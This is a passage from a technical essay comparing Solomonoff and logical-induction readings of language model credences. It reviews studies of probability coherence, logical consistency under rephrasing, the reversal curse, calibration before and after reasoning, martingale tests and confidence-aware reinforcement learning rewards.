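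Paleka and colleagues also tried correcting a model by replacing its answers with the trader's coherent prices. This made GPT-4o mini more consistent on the rules used in the correction, but not reliably more consistent on other rules or more accurate in its forecasts. Enforcing even one rule is difficult. If a question and two successive paraphrases get 50%, 60% and 70%, averaging each answer with the next gives 55% and 65%, which still disagree. A logical inductor has to avoid exploitation by all efficient traders at once, so correcting one pattern at a time imitates it poorly.

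A model can also pass some tests without being informative. A model that always answers 50% passes the tests for negation and paraphrase. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) notes that if a test penalises only totals above 100%, a model can pass by giving low probabilities to both a statement and its negation. That may be right if the question is whether some premises prove the statement or its negation, since they may prove neither, but it is wrong if the question is whether 1,003 is prime, since the number must be either prime or not.

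### Incoherence in newer models

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, gave fifteen models the daily returns of a share over 60 days and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges. In one case, a model gave 40.00% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges, which add up to 78.33%, but gave 81.67% to the two combined. At these prices, a trader who buys a third of a contract on each part and sells a third of a contract on the whole makes 1.1 cents whatever happens.

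The largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked averaged 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. A statement and its negation would yield these profits if their probabilities added up to 100.4% and 140%, respectively. Random variation explains little of the inconsistency in GPT-OSS-120B's answers, because 95% of them were identical in all five repetitions.

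Context had a large effect on coherence. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions about a share into one prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost disappeared. Adding an irrelevant note, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", usually increased the incoherence, sometimes about tenfold. This fits the Solomonoff reading, since log loss rewards consistency only within a text. But a simpler explanation for the single prompt's effect is that a model that sees every range at once can choose a probability for each basic range and get the rest by addition.

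Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven newer models on the law of total probability. Suppose a news source has a 70% chance of being careful, and its report is 90% likely to be true if the source is careful and 50% likely if the source is careless. The overall probability that the report is true should then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 78%. Potash asked the models for the overall probability and each of the other probabilities in separate sessions, then checked whether the answers agreed. He asked some of the questions in three wordings, to separate noise from incoherence that persisted across wordings.

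GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent, with average discrepancies of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had persistent discrepancies that noise cannot explain, equivalent to roughly 7 to 9 points near a probability of 50%. The models almost always passed the simpler test of giving a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 100%. They may have improved on o1-mini in this test, but o1-mini had to forecast real events, while Potash's prompts included the relevant evidence.

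Accuracy alone does not explain the coherence of the best models. On the log-odds scale that Potash uses, GPT-6.1 Sol's average error was about four times its average discrepancy. The logical-induction reading predicts coherence on questions that a model gets wrong. But GPT-6.1 Sol wrote about 400 tokens of reasoning per answer, so its coherence could come from explicit calculation, a habit that developers often reinforce after next-token training. For example, if it always takes "usually" to mean 80% and then does the calculation above, its answers will agree with one another even if the correct figure was 70%.

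#### Questions the model is unsure about

Dragonevskiy comes closer to the decisive test by reading token probabilities from models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, including on facts they were uncertain about. The probabilities were close to coherent within a single question format. But a trader could exploit inconsistencies across formats, and between statements and their negations, for a guaranteed profit of up to 15 cents per dollar staked. The profit would be the same if the probabilities assigned to a statement and its negation added up to 130%. The worst case was the 7-billion-parameter model on facts it was uncertain about.

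This pattern fits a mixture of authors whose weights change with the wording, as in Dragonevskiy's earlier example of two authors with different styles. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) similarly describes a language model as a mixture of views, each with a probability. Such a mixture is coherent as long as the weights stay the same, so one would expect it to be coherent within a format but not across formats.

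Small models may also misread negation, regardless of whom they are imitating. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, reports that Llama 2 70B answered "true" both to "Is an albatross an organism?" and to "Is an albatross not an organism?", though it is hard to imagine an author who believes both.

Dragonevskiy then added a trader to the training and penalized a model whenever the trader could profit from its credences. This cut the guaranteed profit on negation about a hundredfold, and the improvement carried over to a more complex pattern of inference that the training did not include. Evidently the network could be much more coherent than its earlier training had made it. At first, half the runs ended with uninformative credences, but Dragonevskiy prevented this by adding a calibration term. The 7-billion-parameter model's incoherence fell almost to zero, but it also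 became nearly certain of most of its answers. This is a problem because a model that is certain of everything can be perfectly coherent and still often be wrong.

Whether a trader can exploit incoherent probabilities also depends on how many statements the trader can combine. Suppose that a model gives each of the three possible remainders after division by 3 a probability of 50%. A trader who can bet on only two of them cannot guarantee a profit, because those two could each have a probability of 50%. A trader who sells a $1 contract on each of the three collects $1.50 and pays out $1. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that passing every test on pairs does not show that a model's probabilities fit a single distribution. Dragonevskiy notes that checking full coherence is NP-complete, which means nobody knows an efficient method that always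 works. Any feasible reasoner can be coherent only to some degree.

### Logic and mathematics

In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 logic questions and rewrote each in four ways. One question asks whether the ground is wet, given the fact that it is raining and the rule that if it is raining, the ground is wet. One rewrite asks "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?" Another replaces the rule with its contrapositive, that if the ground is not wet, it is not raining. A model counts as consistent on a question only if it gets all five versions right.

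GPT-5.4 mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but was consistent on only 60.3%. If it had been equally accurate on every version, with independent errors, it would have been consistent on about 95%. It answered 98.7% of pairs correctly when a sentence was changed to the passive voice, but only 72.4% when it was changed to its contrapositive. With more reasoning, its overall consistency rose to 85.4%, and o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, reached 96.9%.

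More reasoning did not always help. The larger GPT-5.4 stayed at 86.6% overall. Reasoning improved its answers to nested negations, but its consistency on questions about "all" and "some" fell from 92% to 20%, because it often answered "Cannot be determined" when the premises did determine the answer.

These results slightly favour the Solomonoff reading, since contrapositives and double negations are presumably rarer in ordinary text than passive sentences. But contrapositives and double negations are also harder to work out, so a logical inductor with little time could fail on them too. Yes-or-no answers also exaggerate small differences, since credences of 51% and 49% in two equivalent statements are nearly coherent but produce opposite answers.

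A better test would ask a model, in separate sessions and several wordings, for its credences in mathematical statements it cannot settle. These could be formal sentences about set membership like those described in *On the logical skills of large language models* (2025), which researchers can make as complex as they like, with or without negation. They could also be statements about the smaller factor of a 600-digit number made by multiplying two random 300-digit primes. The smaller factors of such numbers end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 with almost equal frequency, and nobody knows how to find them in a reasonable time. A coherent reasoner's credences in the four possible last digits should add up to 100%. Experimenters would need to compare answers with and without written reasoning, because a model that reasons could explicitly work out that each digit has a probability of about 25%.

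MathArena, a platform for evaluating models on mathematics, also gives them false statements to prove, and *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a grading scheme that considers only whether the model notices that the statement is false. In textbooks, "Prove that" nearly always comes before a true statement, so a text predictor should treat the request as evidence that the statement is true. If a model refuted a statement when asked whether it was true, but tried to prove it when asked for a proof, this would favour the Solomonoff reading. However, training a model to please its users could also produce this behaviour.

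### Consequences of learned statements

A logical inductor's credences must also respect implications. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if an efficient program lists pairs of sentences in which the first implies the second, the inductor comes to give the second at least as much credence as the first, even before it can settle either. If a language model resembled an inductor during training, learning a statement should raise its credence in that statement's simple consequences.

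The best-known counterexample is the reversal curse, which Berglund and colleagues described in 2023. A model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" fails to learn "B is A". It might learn to complete "The 1,229th prime is" with "9,973", for example, and still be unable to complete "9,973 is the". *Enhancing LLM Knowledge Learning through Generalization* (2025) explains that training on the first sentence teaches the network to output B after the input "A is", but not what to output after "B is". Training on reversed text helps, but paraphrasing the training sentence does not.

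*Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) used the original reversal data again. Ordinary fine-tuning still failed completely, even when the model had sixteen attempts at each question. Training the model to reason before answering produced some correct reversals, but putting the facts in the prompt worked best.

This counts against the idea that the training run approximates a logical inductor, but it doesn't support the Solomonoff reading either. People who write that A is B will often also write that B is A, so a good Bayesian mixture over authors would raise the probability of the second sentence after seeing the first. The Solomonoff predictor would also give more weight to a short program that stores facts and prints them in either order, so gradient descent falls short of both ideals here. The trained network does much better when the facts are in its context,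 so the failure seems to lie in how training stores a fact or how the network retrieves it.

### Text frequency

Some tasks, such as reversing a list of words, have a single correct output that does not depend on what people usually write. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that language models would still do better on such tasks when the correct output was a common sequence of words. It also predicted that they would do worse on rare tasks than on equally complex common ones. It based these predictions on the argument that next-token training makes a network sensitive to the statistics of internet text even when they are irrelevant to the task.

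A follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), tested OpenAI's o1 and five earlier models. The four tasks were reversing lists, translating into Pig Latin, swapping articles and decoding shift ciphers, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. All six models were more accurate when the correct output was more probable as text. Reasoning models released after o1 may show less of this effect.

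A text predictor that cannot finish a calculation should behave this way. If its partial decoding of a cipher fits two sentences equally well, and one is a thousand times as common as the other, Bayes' theorem gives the common sentence a probability of 99.9%. The result fits time-limited Solomonoff induction. But a logical inductor short of time would also rely on frequencies, and since people rarely encode nonsense, it might favour the common sentence too. Alternatively, common sequences may simply be easier for a network to reproduce without errors.

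#### GPT-4 and prime numbers

In 2023, researchers reported that GPT-4 had become dramatically worse at recognising primes. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the March version correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 primes, and the June version only 2.4%. GPT-3.5 moved the other way, from 7.4% to 86.8%, according to Fortune (2023). (Fortune describes the test as a single prime, 17,077, asked many times.)

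All the numbers in this test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. A critique, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, repeated the test with 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. If the March version of GPT-4 had called 97.6% of the composites prime too, it would have scored 50% on an equal mix, the same as random guessing. According to the critique, the model listed the possible factors without checking them.

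One could match the two versions of GPT-4 to the two readings. Someone who knows only that 17,077 is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 should put the probability that it is prime at about 38%. If she has to give one answer, she will always say "composite", as the June version nearly always did. A text predictor with the same knowledge, allowing for the tenfold preference for primes described earlier, would put the probability at about 86% and answer "prime", like the March version.

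But pre-training is unlikely to explain why the two models changed in opposite directions within three months. A different mix of exercises in later fine-tuning could have made each model favour one answer. The episode therefore supports neither reading. As in the Collatz experiment, we can infer little about a model's credences from a count of its answers.

More recent systems can usually do the calculation. Rahman and Mishra (2025), in *A Fragile Number Sense*, tested several systems on 100 problems in four categories, including primality testing. The systems were highly accurate on primality and arithmetic but consistently failed at a puzzle that requires combining four numbers to make 24. Ordinary primality questions can therefore no longer distinguish between the two readings for such systems.

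## Tests of released models: how probabilities change with reasoning and with checked answers

The mathematician's probability changed seven times as she tested divisors of 1,003, even though she received no new data. A logical inductor's credences also improve through computation alone, while the Solomonoff predictor's change only with new data. A language model can do more computation by writing out its reasoning.

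A model's answers can improve with reasoning even if it isn't a logical inductor, because a text predictor also responds to information that appears in its context. It is more informative to check whether the model's probabilities are calibrated before and after reasoning, and whether reasoning changes them in a predictable direction.

### What written steps make possible

Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, proves that writing intermediate steps can make up for a very simple network. He considers a linear predictor, which scores each possible next token by adding up fixed weights for the tokens so far, and picks the token with the highest score. A linear predictor cannot tell in one step whether exactly one of two bits is 1, but it can if it first writes an intermediate token, which is 1 if both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. It then adds the two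 bits, subtracts twice that token, and answers 1 if the result is at least 1. For the bits 1 and 1, the result is 2 − 2 = 0, so it correctly answers 0.

Each of these steps is a threshold gate, which outputs 1 if a weighted sum reaches a certain value. Malach shows that a linear predictor that writes one token per gate can compute anything a circuit of these gates can. Any program can be converted into such a circuit, whose number of gates grows polynomially with the program's running time. So for every efficiently computable function, there is a set of worked computations from which a linear predictor can efficiently learn to approximate the function.

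The worked steps are essential because they turn one hard learning problem into many easy ones. Suppose the task is to say whether a hidden subset of n bits contains an odd number of 1s. Methods like gradient descent need a number of steps exponential in n to learn this from answers alone. With about log n intermediate tokens in each training example, a linear predictor can learn it efficiently. Malach also trained a simple network without attention layers to multiply four-digit numbers, using examples that showed every step. It got 96.9% of 1,000 new products exactly right, compared with 1.2% for GPT-3.5 on the same problems.

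The theorem removes one obstacle to the logical-induction reading, the fixed amount of computation per token. A predictor trained on complete records of trial division could test whether 1,003 is prime by writing out the divisions. But mathematicians rarely publish their failed attempts, so ordinary text leaves out many of the steps that the theorem requires. Malach also assumes that every step has a single correct next token, so his theorem does not determine what probability a model should give to "prime" after trying only half of the divisors.

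### Calibration with and without reasoning

The theory that links log loss to calibration mostly concerns single yes-or-no predictions. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended it to complete answers, which a model can phrase in many ways. They asked each model every question 50 times, grouped the responses by final answer, and used the most common answer's share of the responses as the model's confidence. They then checked whether that share matched how often that answer was right.

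They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Two of their four datasets were mathematical. GSM8K contains school word problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2 contains mostly competition-level problems. They tested base models, which have had only next-token training, and models trained further to follow instructions. Each model answered in a word or phrase, in a sentence, or after written reasoning.

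| Model and style of answer | Calibration on the mathematical datasets |
|---|---|
| Base model, immediate answer | Good in nearly all cases, even below 1 billion parameters |
| Base model, after reasoning | Poor: too little confidence |
| Instruction-tuned model, immediate answer | Often poor: usually too much confidence |
| Instruction-tuned model, after reasoning | Poor: too little confidence on GSM8K, too much on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

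Nakkiran and colleagues explain the first row by extending the argument of Błasiok and colleagues that training makes every easy correction. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no correction to its confidence would lower its log loss. They conjecture that training finds such corrections, but have only partial proofs.

To make such a correction, the network has to adjust its first token according to how likely it is to end up with each answer. It can do this when it answers immediately, but when it reasons first, it usually cannot predict at the first token which answer the reasoning will lead to. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this explanation by training a small add-on to predict, from the question alone, how a model's own answers would be distributed. In Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, calibration was better where this distribution was easier for the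 add-on to predict.

The good calibration of immediate answers is a success in handling logical uncertainty. The answer to a word problem follows from the question, so if a model gives its top answer a probability of 30%, and such answers are right 30% of the time, that is a sensible credence for a reasoner that has not done the calculation. But a text predictor with limited time would give the same probabilities wherever the training text usually has the correct answer. The two readings imply different probabilities for questions that people often get wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect their theory to guarantee calibration on such questions, and give the example of TruthfulQA, a dataset of common misconceptions.

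Simple arithmetic explains the low confidence of base models after reasoning. A model that makes a mistake in 10% of its steps will get through a five-step problem without a mistake 59% of the time. If the mistakes lead to many different wrong answers, the correct answer will still be the most common of the 50 answers by a wide margin. Nakkiran and colleagues found this pattern on GSM8K, where the most common answer was almost always right but its share of the answers was much smaller than its accuracy justified.

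If a $1 contract on the most common answer sold for 59 cents, a trader who could draw the 50 samples would make about 41 cents per question. A logical inductor could not keep offering such prices. A perfect predictor of the worked solutions in GSM8K would not make the mistakes, so these models fall short of both ideals.

### Predictable changes of mind

The martingale property, which Falck and colleagues tested on coin tosses, applies to calculation as well as to data. Once the mathematician knew that her number was odd, she put the probability that it was prime at 29%. Testing whether 3 divided it had a one-in-three chance of lowering this probability to zero and a two-in-three chance of raising it to 43%. She could expect the test to change her probability, but the average of the two results, weighted by their chances, was still 29%.

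Both ideals have the martingale property, at least approximately. A Bayesian's current probability equals the expected value of its later probabilities. A logical inductor's probabilities are market prices, which can't keep rising predictably because a trader would profit by buying before each rise and selling after it. The test can therefore show that a model resembles neither ideal, but not which of the two it resembles.

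#### A measurement that every model passes

The result depends on how researchers measure the model's credence. In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) stopped a model every 16 tokens, let it finish its reasoning 16 times from that point, and recorded how often it reached each answer. Credences measured this way satisfy the martingale property automatically, so a model with absurd beliefs would pass as easily as a good one. For example, if half of a model's finished solutions end in the answer "prime" and we group them by their first few lines, the share of "prime" answers must still average one half across the groups, weighted by group size. The probability of a fixed event given a growing context is always a martingale, a fact that *Just on Time* (2026) uses in a proof about a different kind of language model.

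The method can still show how a model settles on an answer. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues applied it to sixteen open models on school and competition mathematics and on science questions. In some solutions the correct answer started behind and overtook the others, while in some it led at first and then fell behind, so further reasoning did harm. Models with instruction tuning were more accurate than their base models, produced fewer different answers, switched their most probable answer less often and settled on one earlier. Some of the recorded changes must be noise, because when the true share is one half, an estimate from 16 samples is typically off by about 12 percentage points.

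#### Beliefs that reinforce themselves

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had a second language model read each step of a model's reasoning and estimate how strongly the text supported a claim. They then fitted a straight line to the relation between the current belief and the next change in it:

change in belief = M × current belief + constant + error.

The slope M, called the Martingale Score, should be zero on average for a rational reasoner. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones.

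Six models reasoned under three kinds of instruction about three kinds of question: forecasts of events, debates about values, and decisions on whether a conference should accept a paper. The score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations, averaging 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for debates. With a score of 0.037, a belief that starts at 80% gains about 2.2 percentage points more per step than one that starts at 20%, and the effect can build up over many steps. On the forecasts, higher scores went with less accurate predictions.

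Random error in the second model's readings is unlikely to explain this. If one reading is too high by chance, the next will tend to be lower, which makes the slope negative. But the score measures what the text expresses, and people who argue for a view in writing often begin cautiously and end firmly, so a model that imitates such writing well could get a positive score. None of the questions was mathematical. He and colleagues included one model trained by reinforcement learning, DeepSeek R1, but did not study such models systematically.

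Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) followed up directly on Falck and colleagues' test in *From Drift to Coherence*. They told Llama 3.1 8B to answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly within one text, and calculated its exact probability for each option every time. Repeating an answer adds neither evidence nor calculation, so the average probabilities should have stayed the same. On a commonsense question, they drifted for about the first five answers and then levelled off. Showing the model five of its own independent answers beforehand removed most of the drift. Kim and colleagues point out that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it.

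#### Confidence in wrong mathematical answers

Evidence from mathematics is thinner, and it mostly concerns whether reasoning makes a model too sure of itself. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) followed a model that takes both images and text, Qwen3-VL-8B, through mathematical problems with figures. At each point in the reasoning, the researchers measured the probability of the answer that the model eventually gave. Some increase was inevitable, because they looked only at the answer on which the model finally settled. But the probability of wrong answers grew about as fast as that of correct ones, whereas sound reasoning should have raised it less. (The comparison leaves out the starting levels, so the wrong answers may still have ended lower.)

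Researchers usually measure such failures with the expected calibration error, which groups answers by the model's confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups. A model that is always 90% confident and is right 60% of the time has an error of 0.30. In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026), the error of confidence based on token probabilities rose from 0.186 at the first step of reasoning to 0.312 at the eighth. Harder questions tend to need more steps, which could explain part of the rise.

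More recent models have the same difficulty when they state their confidence in words. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after solving problems, and found both poorly calibrated on mathematics and logic. The confidence they stated afterwards was often better. On logic problems, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6's calibration error rose from 0.341 to 0.472 after it reasoned, and the chance that it was more confident in a correct answer than in an incorrect one fell from about 77% to 70%. A logical inductor's guarantee allows credences to get worse with more computation for a while, but not indefinitely.

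### Training on checked answers

Developers now commonly follow next-token training with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions, the program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the tokens of solutions whose answers match more likely. A wrong answer gets no reward, even if many web pages repeat it. For formal proofs, a proof checker replaces the answer key.

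This feedback is much closer to a deductive process than a text corpus is, because it depends on what is correct instead of on what an author wrote. But a deductive process eventually supplies every theorem, whereas the model receives rewards only for its own solutions to problems that developers chose. A failed proof attempt also doesn't show that the statement is false.

The reward also changes what the model's probabilities mean. Suppose that, after all the reasoning it can do, a model has good grounds for giving one answer 60% and another 40%. Those probabilities would minimize log loss on the correct answers. But if a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, sampling answers in those proportions earns 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 points on average, while always giving the first answer earns 0.6. Training on this reward therefore pushes the first answer's probability towards 100%, even though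 the model has learned nothing more about the problem.

Any later training that doesn't reward accurate probabilities can worsen a model's calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version trained further on example responses, again with log loss, were better calibrated than a version trained on preferences between pairs of responses.

#### Rewarding accurate confidence

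Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a 7-billion-parameter model state its confidence q after each answer, and changed the reward to

1 if correct, 0 if not, minus (q − 1)² if correct or q² if not.

The subtracted part is the Brier score, the squared error of the stated confidence. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, claiming 100% scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average, while claiming 60% scores 0.36. Stating the true chance p scores p² on average. The model therefore gets the highest average score by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true chance of being right.

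Log loss could not replace the Brier score here because it has no upper limit. A model that is right half the time and reports 50% confidence would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 points (using natural logarithms). It would score higher, at 0, by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained one set of models on 15,000 math problems and another on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The table gives the expected calibration error of the models' stated confidence.

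| Training | Mathematics, after training on mathematics | HotpotQA, after training on HotpotQA | Six other datasets, after training on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token training only | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and accurate confidence | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Rewarding correctness alone seems to have improved calibration on the subject of the training, but evidently only because the model became more accurate. Its confidence was no better a guide to which answers were right. The HotpotQA model was right 63% of the time, so 100% confidence in every answer would give an error of 0.37, which matches the model's error. On the other datasets it was right 53.9% of the time, and 100% confidence would give 0.46, again matching its error. On mathematics, too, its confidence distinguished correct answers from wrong ones no better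 than chance.

The base model's error of 0.39 on mathematics probably differs from the good calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues found because the two studies measured confidence differently. Nakkiran and colleagues measured how often a model gives each answer, whereas Damani and colleagues asked the model to state its confidence as a number. Next-token training does little to make the two agree, since people who write "I'm 90% sure" are not describing a network's chance of success.

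Later work refines the same reward. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, had models state their confidence before and after reasoning. The target for the first statement was the share of several attempts at the problem that succeeded, and the target for the second was whether the particular answer was correct. On mathematical problems, this cut a 7-billion-parameter model's calibration error by 52.5% compared with the best method that asks for confidence only once. A model that met both targets perfectly would also satisfy the martingale property, because its chance of success before reasoning is the average of its chances afterwards. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) also trains confidence at intermediate steps, an approach it describes as largely unexplored. *RL-ARC* (2026) adds the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning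 to the confidence it states at the end.

The evidence that such training carries over to new subjects is mixed. Damani and colleagues found better calibration on datasets outside the training. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), however, a model trained with the Brier score on trivia had a calibration error of about 0.16 on trivia and 0.33 on GSM8K. A logical inductor's guarantee covers every subject its language can express, so good calibration only on problems similar to the training ones would fall well short of it.

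### Next-token training and what developers add to it

Damani and colleagues say in a footnote that a model's answer is already right or wrong once it is given, but a predictor with limited computation can still be uncertain which. This is logical uncertainty, and their reward scores it directly. The closest ideal is Kosoy's optimal estimator. Human errors keep ordinary text from matching that ideal, and checked answers largely remove those errors.

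Even so, training on checked answers doesn't produce the coherence that distinguishes a logical inductor. A reward for accurate confidence scores each question separately, so if the training problems came from the two sources in the earlier primality example, it would still favour probabilities that add up to 139%. Damani and colleagues report that their models less often gave high confidence to contradictory answers to the same question, but did not test different questions that are logically related.

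The effects of training on checked answers therefore give little support to the logical-induction reading of next-token prediction itself. The best support here comes from base models. Their immediate answers to mathematical questions are calibrated without any feedback on correctness, and they find more correct answers when they write out their reasoning. But a time-limited text predictor would also do both. Where the two kinds of training lead to different results, as in the 60% example, the reward for correctness discards the probabilities that next-token training keeps.

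Recent success at hard mathematics does not help to choose between the readings either. A program that searched exhaustively for proofs, without using probabilities, could in principle find the same ones. Once a model has solved a problem, it should be nearly certain of the answer under both readings, so solved problems provide almost no information about its credences. Benchmarks usually score unsolved problems as zero and do not record the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers.
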